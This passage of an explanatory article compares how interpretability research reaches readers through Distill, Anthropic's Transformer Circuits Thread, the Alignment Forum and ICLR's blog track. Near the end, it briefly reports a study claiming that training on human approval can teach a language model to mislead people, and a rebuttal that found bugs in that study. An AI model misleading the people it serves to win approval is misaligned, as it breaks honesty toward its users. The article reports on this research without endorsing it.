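# Publishing interpretability research outside peer review: Distill, the Transformer Circuits Thread and the Alignment Forum

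## Which channels does interpretability research use besides peer-reviewed venues?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and the connections between them. Developers don't write these parts by hand. They design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and produces a program that works without their knowing how. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe one main approach, reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that an explanation is only a candidate until it has been tested.

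Much of this research has appeared on the researchers' own websites or on a discussion forum, without first being accepted by a journal or conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that until mid-2023 most of the work circulated on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Little of it reached a conference, or even arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers post their papers. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Conference papers came later, but researchers kept using the informal outlets.

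### What the research is about

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is about basketball". Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated features rather than just one. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. This is still a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues note that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

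A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out one computation. The standard small example involves attention heads, the components that let a language model use earlier parts of a text. Given the letters ABABA, some heads find an earlier A, others attend to the letter after it, and the model predicts B. Researchers call these induction heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that a complete explanation would also cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting a new one.

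A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding features. It is a small two-layer network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. If *x* is the model's activity at some point in a text, written as a list of numbers, the autoencoder looks for an approximation

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d* is a fixed direction from the list and each *f* measures how active that direction is. Training rewards an accurate sum and pushes most of the *f* values to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given entry is active and try to name what they have in common.

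In the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der and colleagues compare two sparse autoencoders on a small language model's wrong answer. Asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, the model had answered 95 instead of 88. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, which works on one word or word fragment at a time, identified features for arithmetic statements, digits and numbering systems. A second one, which the group trained on the average activity over a whole reply, identified a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

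Lists of named features can miss much of what a model uses. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with a 16-million-entry autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A feature can look convincing even when the list it comes from is this incomplete, which is one reason it matters who checks these findings.

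### The ordinary route for a paper

Researchers normally submit machine-learning papers to a conference, and often post them on arXiv as preprints before or during the review. Two of the main conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS accepted submissions until 6 May, released reviews to authors on 22 July, and announced decisions on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline. Final versions were due on 6 November, for a meeting in December. ICLR is quicker. For its 2027 meeting, the submission deadline was 25 September 2026 and decisions are due on 16 December, a little under twelve weeks later, compared with seventeen weeks in the previous cycle.

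These figures cover one attempt. A rejected paper can go to another conference, where review starts again. Workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference, decide faster. NeurIPS suggested that contributors submit by 29 August 2026 and required workshops to send decisions by 29 September. Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accept papers on a rolling schedule (NeurIPS, 2026).

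At ICLR, authors and reviewers do not see each other's names, and the reviews are public. During the discussion period, anyone with an account on OpenReview, the site that hosts the process, can comment under their own name, and authors can revise the paper in response. Nobody can delete a submission after the deadline, even if its authors withdraw it. NeurIPS has rules to keep reviewers independent, and can reject a paper unread if someone has declared a false conflict of interest to influence who reviews it.

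A preprint on arXiv skips peer review. Moderators screen submissions for subject and form but do not judge whether the results are right. arXiv also provides a stable record. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (Yuan, 2026) has a permanent identifier and a submission date of 23 November 2026, and by early December it was on its second numbered version. A reader who cites the first version can still find it.

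### The other channels

Distill was an online machine learning journal that a small group of volunteer editors ran from 2016 to 2021. It is now on indefinite hiatus. Its founders wanted work that does not fit into a PDF, such as interactive diagrams, to count as an academic contribution. Distill had editors and outside reviewers, so it was more an unusual journal than an informal channel. Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published their Circuits thread there between March 2020 and April 2021, and the term "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared in public in that series.

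Several researchers from Distill's Circuits thread moved to the AI company Anthropic, whose interpretability team has published a successor, the Transformer Circuits Thread, on its own site since 2021. (A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models.) The site carries both long papers and short posts, and it is still active. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), posted there on 3 December 2026, announced a shift towards work with near-term uses in AI safety.

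Anthropic also publishes the Circuits Updates on the same site. These are collections of short notes that go back at least to *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023). Some notes preview work that the team expects to publish in full, and others record minor points that will never become a paper. In recent editions, the team asks readers to treat the results roughly as they would a colleague's brief, informal report at a lab meeting, not as "a mature paper".

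The Alignment Forum is a discussion site for research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human values. It opened in 2018 and is run by the team behind LessWrong, an older and broader forum, on the same software and database. The forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a question-and-answer page from 2021, says that about 50 to 100 members could post without review. It also argues that immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", meaning readers' votes, would serve a young field better than journals or conferences. Posts by non-members appear on LessWrong regardless, but need approval to appear on the Alignment Forum. The forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* promises a decision within three days.

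Large laboratories use the forum too. On 1 December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues posted *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, explaining why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction. Nanda discussed that post and a companion piece in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which he said he gave the day after both went online.

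The same work can also be published through two channels. In two paragraphs of the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) summarise an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The experiments are in a LessWrong post, and the code and an interactive demonstration are on two other sites. Someone who finds a mistake can report it in several places, and a reader of the summary may not see the report.

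| Channel | Who decides what appears | Who checks before release | Who can object afterwards, and where | Can the text change? | Permanent identifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference (ICLR) | The conference's chairs | Anonymous reviewers | Anyone logged in to OpenReview, during the discussion period | Yes, during discussion and for the final version | Yes, an OpenReview record |
| arXiv | The authors, subject to moderation | Moderators, for subject and form only | Anyone, but elsewhere | Yes, as a new numbered version | Yes |
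| Distill | The editors | Editors and outside reviewers | Readers, on the code-hosting site GitHub | Yes, with a public history | Yes, a DOI (the standard code for journal articles) |
| Transformer Circuits papers | Anthropic's team | Colleagues, and outside readers whom the team invites | Anyone, but elsewhere | Yes, at Anthropic's discretion | No, only a web address |
| Circuits Updates | Anthropic's team | Colleagues, sometimes a named editor | Anyone, but elsewhere | Yes, at Anthropic's discretion | No, only a web address |
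| Alignment Forum | Members for their own posts; members or administrators for the rest | Nobody, for members' posts | Members there, anyone with an account on LessWrong | Yes, by the author | No, only a web address |
| LessWrong | The author, though moderators screen newcomers | Nobody, for established users | Anyone with an account, under the post | Yes, by the author | No, only a web address |

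Of all these channels, the forums have the weakest checks before release, but they are among the best places to object afterwards because a critic can reply directly under the claim. By contrast, colleagues read a paper before it goes up on Anthropic's site, but an outsider who disagrees has to publish somewhere else and hope the original's readers find it.

### Unreviewed, fast and preliminary

"Unreviewed", "fast" and "preliminary" are separate properties, though people who criticise or defend these channels often treat them as one. Work is unreviewed if no independent party decided whether to accept it, fast if little time passed between getting the result and releasing it, and preliminary if its authors regard the result as unfinished.

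*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Emmanuel Ameisen and 26 colleagues, appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread without peer review, but it sets out a full method for mapping the steps by which a model reaches an answer. It builds on a sparse autoencoder variant that the same team had introduced the year before.

Researchers can publish quickly and still have their work reviewed. Dan Braun and colleagues posted a finished paper on a new way to train sparse autoencoders in May 2024, and by July it had passed review for a workshop at ICML, another large conference. Workshop review is lighter than the main conference's, but independent reviewers still assess the paper.

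Peer-reviewed papers that present only preliminary work are harder to find, because authors who want to get past reviewers have little reason to call their results unfinished. The nearest example is probably *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit that GPT-2, an early language model, uses to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. The paper went through ICLR's review at the normal pace and came out in 2023. Wang and colleagues wrote in its abstract that their tests had exposed gaps in the explanation. Preliminary notes can also be slow to appear. In the July 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah reconsiders a paper that the team had published in 2021.

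If an unreviewed note that was also hurried and tentative turns out to be wrong, the lack of peer review may not be to blame. Another month of experiments might have caught the error just as well.

### What counts as reliable

Reliability here means both whether a stated finding holds when others test it and how soon someone finds and marks an error. Authors should answer only for what they claimed, so reporting a circuit in one small model is not an error if a larger model lacks it. Marking an error means putting the correction where the next reader of the original will see it, so a refutation on another website counts for less than a notice at the top of the page.

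Others have tested some of Anthropic's work. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the method of Ameisen and colleagues to a case where researchers already knew the mechanism and could compare the output with it.

Researchers also use these channels to recheck their own results. In the September edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee returned to an earlier Anthropic paper's result on how a model represents translations of the same text. The measured overlap, which is the share of active features that two translations have in common, had risen with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact of stray activations or a flawed feature list, or it could have meant that the model understands a passage better as it reads further. They compared the first and last sentences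 of paired English and French paragraphs and found more overlap between the last sentences. For unrelated sentences, the last ones overlapped less than the first. Both results favour the second explanation and support the original finding. This evidence is useful but weaker than an independent replication, because it came from the team that made the claim.

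## How did Distill review and publish research?

Distill started informally in 2016 and launched as a journal on 20 March 2017. The founding editors were Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, announced the launch in *Distill*, published on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator jointly established the journal. Google and OpenAI also employed some of the journal's authors.

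In *Research Debt*, Distill founders Olah and Carter (2017) argued that researchers in their field rush out new ideas without explaining them properly, so everyone who needs those ideas later has to work them out alone. They called this backlog of poorly explained ideas "research debt", after the "technical debt" that programmers build up when they write code in a hurry.

They also gave a rough formula. Suppose that *N* researchers all need to follow each other's work. The effort each of them spends is about

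*a* + *bN*

where *a* is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and *b* is the effort of understanding one colleague's. If everyone puts more into *a*, then *b* falls, and *b* is the part that grows with the size of the field. Olah's blog posts averaged more than 100,000 readers, so a change that saved each reader one second saved about 28 hours in total. If *b* stays high, people cope by specialising, and the field breaks up into groups that can't follow each other.

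Olah and Carter thought that many researchers would like to do this explaining, but it didn't count as a research contribution, so it was hard to build a career on it. They made Distill a journal to address this. Its articles had DOIs and appeared in Google Scholar, so an author could list an interactive explanation on a CV beside conference papers. A journal was also neutral ground for authors from several institutions, whereas the owner of a personal blog tends to get most of the credit for work published there.

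Distill's first articles had only informal review, but after that a normal research article had to pass review by an editor and outside reviewers. People still mistake Distill for a blog because its articles were web pages, Olah had moved there from his own popular blog, and Distill gave away its page template. Researchers such as David Ha used the template to publish articles on their own sites, where Distill's editors had no say. The editors worried about the confusion. They refused articles that closely matched work published elsewhere, partly so that nobody would see Distill as the place for the blog post that accompanies an arXiv paper.

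### From submission to publication

Authors submitted a complete article by putting it in a repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and emailing the editors. An editor first judged whether the article suited the journal, a step Distill estimated would take one to four weeks. The editor then chose outside reviewers, who sent detailed comments over roughly one to three months. All of this took place in GitHub "issues", the discussion threads programmers use to report bugs.

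When Distill published an article, it also made the article's repository public, so readers can see the reviews, the authors' replies and the changes to the text. If Distill rejected an article, the authors decided whether to share the reviews. The public record therefore includes the problems that reviewers raised in accepted articles, but not necessarily the problems that led Distill to reject others. ICLR, by contrast, also publishes its reviews of rejected papers.

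Review continued after publication. Any reader could open an issue, and Distill's moderators oversaw the discussion. If the author didn't deal with a significant problem, Distill said it "may" display the problem in the article's margin. A margin note is an unusually good way to mark an error because readers see the objection beside the claim, but Distill didn't promise to add one. In 2018 the editors reported that readers had fixed typos, made more thorough edits and started some discussions with authors. These contributions were useful, but they mostly didn't test results.

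The time estimates look optimistic. They add up to between five weeks and four months, depending on how quickly authors responded. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about publishing in Distill, one author advised others to expect review to take about twice as long as at a conference, which would often mean half a year or more. Writing also took about twice as long, and the author threw away the whole draft a couple of times. Distill told authors that a good article often took over 100 hours to write and illustrate.

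### What reviewers looked for

To be published in Distill, an article had to advance the research community's discussion, communicate outstandingly well, and show scientific integrity. A better explanation of a known result could meet the first criterion. Integrity meant reporting results accurately, summarizing them faithfully, and being open about weaknesses.

Distill turned these criteria into a worksheet for reviewers, with eleven questions to score from 1 to 5. One question covered the significance of the contribution, and five covered communication: structure, writing, diagram style, diagram impact, and how readable the article was given the difficulty of its topic. The last five covered whether the evidence supported the claims, whether the authors examined the limitations, how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results, whether the article cited relevant work, and its overall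 intellectual honesty. Conjecture was welcome if the authors clearly labelled it.

Distill's reviewers answered as many questions about communication as about scientific soundness, which gave communication much more weight than it gets at most journals. For the replication question, reviewers scored how easy it would be to repeat the work, but did not have to repeat it themselves.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* is an interpretability article that went through this process. It is about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. With the method in the article, a researcher has to choose a "baseline" that stands for missing information, such as a black image or a blurred copy of the original image. The article compares several baselines.

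Ruth Fong, Sara Hooker and an anonymous reviewer reviewed the article. Fong and Hooker were well placed to find mistakes, because the article's blurred baseline came from an idea in a paper Fong had co-written, and its section on evaluation discusses a test that Hooker and colleagues had proposed. The authors credited the three reviewers with substantially improving the original submission.

In the published version, the authors acknowledged that they had settled little. They tested each method on 1,000 images by removing the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's output fell. They then explained that this test might mislead, because a picture with missing pixels is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and that alone might lower its output. They called some of their own settings "somewhat arbitrary" and did not name a best baseline. An article like this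 would have been hard to publish at many conferences. According to the blog post on publishing in Distill, it was difficult to get a deep learning paper accepted without a table showing that one's own method performed best.

### Editors who were also authors

Few people had both the research background and the design skills that Distill wanted, and several of those who did ran the journal. The *Distill 2017* page of ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists five papers, and Olah or Carter was an author of three.

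Editors could not take part in reviewing their own articles, or any others on which they couldn't be objective. For these articles, Distill appointed an acting editor from the relevant research community who was independent of the authors. The review log recorded the acting editor's name, which became public if Distill published the article. At first the editors found acting editors through the steering committee, but they needed them so often that they set up a separate procedure in 2018.

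This arrangement deals with the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a milder one, because the editors still chose the person who would judge their colleague. The editors acknowledged that in such a small field they would have prior relationships with some authors, and they required people to disclose these relationships during review.

### The 2018 figures and the change of policy

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and had over a million unique readers, according to its first annual update (Distill, 2018). The papers averaged 23 citations in Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2% of academic journals in a standard index, but they called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers with a large impact. With only 12 papers and about 280 citations in total, one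 or two popular articles could also account for much of the average.

The readership figure is more impressive, and it fits the founders' aim of helping many readers with one good explanation. But neither number is evidence about whether the articles were correct.

Distill's editors knew that most researchers couldn't design such articles alone, so they coached authors through the process. This could take 20 to 80 unpaid hours per article, on top of the editors' normal jobs. An editor who had spent weeks improving an article was then in the awkward position of deciding whether to reject it, and some authors got a slow and indecisive review as a result.

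In 2018 Distill dropped the mentorship policy. Authors now had to submit a complete article, which the editors would assess as it stood. Articles already in the system stayed under the old rules by default. But Distill (2021) wrote that each article still needed significant help from the editors, though generally less than the early articles, some of which had taken more than 50 hours.

In the same 2018 update, the editors also said they suspected that their high standards encouraged authors to hold back results until they were polished, which might be bad for the field. They said they were considering options but changed nothing at the time.

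### The discussion article of 2019

Distill first tried a new format for examining a paper that had already appeared elsewhere. On 6 May 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published a paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They argued that adversarial examples often exploit "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help predict the right answer but that people can't see and a tiny alteration can reverse. This differed from a common view that adversarial examples exploit flaws in the classifier, which better training might remove.

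In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a classifier would assign it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone, and it could still classify ordinary, correctly labelled images. They concluded that the invisible alterations had taught the network something true about cats. In a second experiment, they built a dataset from the internal representations of a network that resists adversarial examples. Networks that they trained on this dataset in the ordinary way also had some resistance.

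Results about adversarial examples are easy to get wrong, because the researcher has to play both attacker and defender and may use a weak attack without noticing. Distill invited comments on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* from people already working on its results and from experts whom the editors approached. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments with replies from the original authors, and came out on 6 August, three months after the paper.

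Some of the commenters spent weeks on new experiments. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had been sceptical, but each independently rebuilt the experiment that used wrong labels and got the same result. Nakkiran found that the result held under many variations. He also confirmed part of the second experiment by training models on the dataset the original authors supplied. This is a weaker check because it can't reveal a fault in how they made the dataset. None of the commenters reported a failed replication.

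Goh also tested a rival explanation. In one of the two versions of their mislabelled dataset, Ilyas and colleagues had picked the new labels at random. Let *f*(*x*) be a visible pattern that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let *y* be the random label, also +1 or −1. Before the images are altered, the average of *f*(*x*) × *y* is zero, so the pattern carries no information about the label. But altering an image towards its new label can shift *f*(*x*) slightly towards *y*, which raises the average above zero. A network might learn to recognise cats from this weak correlation between the visible pattern and the label, without using invisible patterns.

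Goh showed that this "leakage" explains a little of the result in the random version. He found no evidence of it in the other version, which gave each class its own fixed wrong label. In that version, a visible dog pattern always goes with the same wrong label, so a network that relied on it would do badly on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-label version with this problem in mind.

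Nakkiran's comment had more effect on what the paper claimed. He constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing about real images, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed and wrote that they had never meant to deny this, though the paper's title, which called adversarial examples "not bugs", made that misreading natural. They said they would add two "non-claims" to the paper, to make clear that it did not claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that they come purely from the dataset.

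NeurIPS also reviewed *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), for its December 2019 meeting. In a published one-paragraph summary verdict, NeurIPS reported that the reviewers had agreed early on that the paper was very good, and urged the authors to make the changes they had promised. The reviewers' full reports would have been more detailed, but conference reviewers rarely have weeks to rebuild an experiment.

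The editors later took the discussion article as evidence that reviewers will work far harder when a paper matters to them and their comments count as publications. That seems right for this paper, which people were already arguing about on social media and in reading groups. It's much less clear whether anyone would volunteer several weeks to review an obscure paper.

### The Circuits thread

In March 2020 Distill tried using a thread to publish work that was too small or too early for a full article. Olah and colleagues wanted to explain the neurons and connections of InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, one by one, but a single circuit was an odd topic for a normal paper. In the thread, short articles on one research programme could appear as they were ready. They carried a notice that the work was exploratory and appeared alongside critical commentary by experts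 in neighbouring fields.

Anyone could join the thread's Slack channel to discuss the work, suggest an article or ask for a small project. More than 300 people joined within the first few months, though only about 20 were active. Nine articles had come out in the thread by April 2021. Distill planned to try two threads before deciding whether the format worked. The other thread was on self-organising systems.

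The thread had its own rules for accepting articles. Existing contributors decided which other articles to include, and an editor uninvolved in the thread stepped in only if they disagreed. The rules did not call for outside reviewers. Distill's general policy allowed it to publish invited material without peer review if it clearly marked the material, and the thread's articles have a header describing them as part of an experimental format of invited articles and commentary. Publication in Distill therefore doesn't show that the Circuits articles passed the same review as the saliency map article.

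This safeguard was also looser than Distill's usual one. Olah and Carter both contributed to the thread. For a normal article by either of them, Distill would have brought in someone independent from the start. For the thread, it did so only after a dispute, and a small group with a shared research programme may rarely dispute whether its own approach is sound.

Informal comments made up for some of this. One early article thanks eleven people for their feedback. Authors also checked their own work extensively. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), for example, describes fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred. The authors first generated synthetic images that activate these neurons as strongly as possible. They then looked at the real photographs that activated the neurons most, which included a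 hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. They also made artificial patterns, varied the angle and the difference in detail between the two sides, and recorded each neuron's response. Finally, they traced the connections from earlier layers and found the structure they expected, with one group of neurons for fine detail and another for coarse detail.

They found similar neurons in three other image classifiers, all about 30% of the way through the network. Together, the tests are decent evidence, and the later steps would probably have revealed a misreading of the synthetic images. But the authors chose all the tests themselves and did not need to convince anyone outside the thread that they were sufficient.

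## Why did Distill stop in 2021, and what took its place?

On 2 July 2021, about three months after the last article in the Circuits thread, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus and said they might extend it indefinitely, which they later did. They kept handling papers already under review and let the two threads continue. Olah drafted the announcement with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. They wrote that the volunteers were burnt out and had also stopped believing in the idea behind the journal.

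The founders had hoped that if interactive articles appeared in a proper journal, institutions would give their authors credit and more people would write them. By 2021 the editors thought both assumptions were wrong. In their view, liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones weren't persuaded by a journal's name. They also thought that what mainly held authors back was the enormous amount of work these articles took and how few people had both the scientific and the design skills, rather than the lack of a venue.

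The editors also thought that running a journal interfered with their most useful work. They mentored authors whose papers they might then have to reject. They wrote some of the best articles themselves, which looked corrupt even when someone independent decided whether to publish them. They concluded that most authors would do better to publish on their own websites.

### How well the reasons hold up

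The editors' claim about recognition is mostly an impression. They had talked to many authors but offered no survey of hiring committees or comparison of careers. Four years is also a short time for a new journal to earn a reputation. A committee that ignores an unfamiliar journal may still count a NeurIPS paper, so the claim, if true, is a reason not to found a journal for prestige but little evidence about established venues.

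There is better evidence that effort was the bottleneck. The editors knew how many hours they had put into other people's articles and had seen how long authors took. But Distill's 2018 update reported that a prize for good explanations had drawn 59 submissions, several of them lecture series many hours long, and that the editors hadn't managed to judge them in time. Plenty of people were evidently willing to explain things, so the shortage was probably of polished interactive articles in particular.

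This point also supports self-publication less than the editors implied, because an author who leaves the journal still has to make the diagrams, but without an editor's help.

The editors wrote about mentoring from their own experience, and their account is convincing. Their advice often came too late to change an article's foundations. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the authors offered co-authorship. An editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently, and one who declined got no credit for tens of hours of work. Letting another editor make the decision solved only part of this, because the journal would still be publishing yet another article by one of its editors. Most journals don't have this problem because they don't offer this kind of help.

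Outsiders did object to the editors' own articles. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, criticised the journal fifteen months after its launch in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018). He counted 26 authors across ten articles, of whom 21 worked for Google and 12 had been editors of Distill. Google also owned the journal's web domain. The founders had called Distill independent, but Anderson could find no record of a separate organisation, and neither the editors nor an adviser answered his emails. He wrote that it was tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal", though he found its use of GitHub for peer review intriguing.

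His figure of 12 counts bylines, and the 26 presumably does too, because only three people had been both author and editor: Olah on six articles, Carter on five and Arvind Satyanarayan on one. Satyanarayan became an editor two months after his article came out. Google employees had 9 of the other 14 bylines, so the concentration went beyond the people running the journal, though it doesn't show that Distill accepted a bad article.

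By 2021 Olah had left Google, and the complaint the editors reported was about editors publishing in their own journal. They had turned down several of their own articles to avoid this criticism, even though they thought readers would have valued them. They guessed from readership figures and friendly comments that every critic was outnumbered by "many silent but happy readers". As a remedy, Anderson had proposed separating the journal from Google and adding an editorial board and professional management. Editors publishing their own work would have been much less of a problem at a bigger journal with more outside authors.

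The people who burned out reported it themselves, but the cause is less certain. The editors blamed conflicting goals, standards they couldn't meet and unclear limits on their responsibilities to authors. Because several volunteers had burned out, they thought the structure was partly at fault. Simple overwork might explain it just as well, since the volunteers also had full-time research jobs and paid staff might have coped.

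Most of these reasons count against running a small volunteer journal that mentors its authors and has extremely high standards. The editors considered handing Distill to someone else, but they felt protective of its odd character and preferred to preserve it as it was. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill would discourage other people from starting something better.

### The case for self-publication

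The editors also made a separate case against journals in general, but began by conceding that review has several benefits. Journal review can guard against misinformation and irreproducible results, and spare readers papers that aren't worth their time. Junior researchers may have no other source of feedback. Review can push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism, and hiding names may make decisions fairer. The editors doubted that journals were the most effective way to get these benefits, given the burden review places on everyone involved.

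The editors thought reviewers were spending their effort on the wrong papers. They believed that for every paper whose errors could seriously affect the public, such as one about COVID, there were thousands that only a handful of specialists would read, often the same specialists who review them. They proposed concentrating review on important or controversial papers. Their evidence was the 2019 discussion of a paper on adversarial examples, which is weak support for a general policy because the paper was already famous.

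Under such a policy, someone would have to decide which papers are important, and that is much of an editor's job now. A paper's importance may also become clear only later. Other researchers can build on an obscure note for a year or two before anybody thinks to dispute it.

The editors' argument about speed and format was stronger. Authors who self-publish don't have to wait, fit a journal's scope or produce a PDF. The editors also argued that informal review, where authors ask colleagues for comments, is often better than formal review, because authors have good reason to organise it quickly and colleagues are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept a paper.

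This is plausible for well-connected authors, but newcomers have fewer colleagues to ask, and colleagues are the people most likely to share an author's assumptions. The editors acknowledged that journal-like bodies would still be important in a few cases, and they hoped to support fairness and feedback for junior researchers in other ways.

To make up for the loss of neutral ground, the editors suggested that authors from several institutions could put an article on its own website, as David Ha and collaborators had done with *World Models*, so that no single author or employer would appear to own it. They also imagined a "Distill Arxiv", a server that would host interactive articles without reviewing them. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, notes that arXiv has begun to offer papers as web pages, which makes embedded interactive figures easier to imagine, but authors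 normally still have to write for a format designed for print.

### Workshops, a journal and a conference track

Distill's template remained free to use. It gives a web page the journal's look and standard academic features such as citations, but an author who uses it still has to find reviewers. The editors suggested VISxAI, the Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability, to authors who wanted a venue.

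VISxAI began in 2018, before Distill's hiatus, as a workshop at IEEE VIS, a visualisation conference. IEEE VIS has scheduled the ninth workshop for 9 November 2026 in Boston. Of the venues that still exist, VISxAI is the closest to Distill in format. The call for papers for the *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024) required every submission to be visual and interactive, and listed a "Distill-style blog post" as one of the suggested forms. Authors could attach a conventional paper, but reviewers judged the interactive piece and were free to ignore the paper. Authors heard back five weeks after the deadline.

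The workshop presented only twelve pieces in 2024 and seven in 2025, which fits the Distill editors' view that few people can make such things. Some are about interpretability, including *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, which won an award in 2024. The pool of reviewers is small too. Two of the seven pieces in VISxAI's *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025) have an author on the programme committee. This is ordinary for a workshop, but the same shortage of people made Distill look incestuous to Anderson.

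The Journal of Visualization and Interaction followed in 2023, with an optional experimental track for interactive formats and for articles that authors keep updating. *New open access journal on visualization and interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, welcomed the plan and said that some of Distill's articles had probably had more impact than conventional papers on the same topics.

The journal's editors assign each submission to three expert reviewers, who discuss it with the authors and try to improve it. Submissions and reviews stay public even if the journal rejects the article, according to *How to submit to JoVI*, whereas Distill let authors decide whether to make theirs public after a rejection. By August 2023 the first experimental submission was under open review on GitHub, and the journal had agreed to publish extended versions of that year's VISxAI pieces after a second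 round of review (Journal of Visualization and Interaction, 2023). Interactive articles therefore have a reviewed, journal-like venue again, but its field is visualisation, so an article whose main contribution was a new circuit in a language model would probably be out of place.

ICLR has attracted far more authors than Distill by asking less of them. It opened a blog post track in 2022, and its *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 explicitly rejects the "100+ hours" in Distill's guidelines and asks for ideas and clear writing rather than professional graphics. Authors can review past work, point out its shortcomings or describe an idea that failed. The organisers accepted more than 50 posts for 2026, whereas Distill had published 12 papers by August 2018.

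The review process borrows from both Distill and ordinary conferences. ICLR's *A more open process* explains that an author submits an anonymous post through GitHub, and software turns it into a public web page with a layout called "distill", which can include interactive figures. Reviewers read the live page and file their reports on OpenReview. In 2026 authors waited eleven weeks for a decision. ICLR's *Reviewing Process* tells reviewers to judge whether a post adds significantly to the papers it cites and whether its arguments are accurate and convincing.

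ICLR also has rules against self-promotion. Authors must declare whether they have recently worked with the people whose paper they discuss, or share an institution with them, and reviewers check whether the post is too flattering or unfairly harsh. Authors may not advertise their own past papers or their laboratory's. These rules would have dealt with much of Anderson's complaint, but they also make the track a poor place for a team to explain its own earlier results, as Distill's authors often did.

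Some posts serve the same purpose as Distill's discussion article. ICLR (2026) accepted one by Andy Arditi about a 2025 interpretability result from Park and colleagues, who gave language models long random walks through a network of linked words. They found that the models' internal representations of the words came to mirror the network, as if a model first built a map of it and then used the map to choose the next step. Arditi proposed a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so a model can choose a valid next word with induction heads alone, by repeating whatever followed the current word earlier.

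Arditi disabled the heads involved, and performance fell much more than when he disabled random heads. He then gave each word a random representation and mixed it with the previous word's, as some of these heads do. One round of mixing was enough to produce the map-like picture. The map may therefore be a by-product of how the model solves the task.

In another post, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined an ICLR 2025 paper which reported that training on human approval can unintentionally teach a model to mislead people. They found major bugs in the code and, after fixing them for one of the experiments, found no evidence for the paper's claim. Both posts are the kind of work Distill's editors wanted more of, and both went through review. But ICLR relies on people choosing to submit such posts, whereas Distill's editors approached critics and published the original authors'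 replies beside the comments.

ICLR's organisers believe that few researchers keep a blog because blog posts get less recognition than papers, and they offer a poster at the main conference for each accepted post. The track's popularity suggests that recognition from a venue matters. But ICLR reduced the amount of work at the same time as it added a prestigious name, so we can't tell from the number of submissions which of the two attracted authors.

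### Laboratories' own pages

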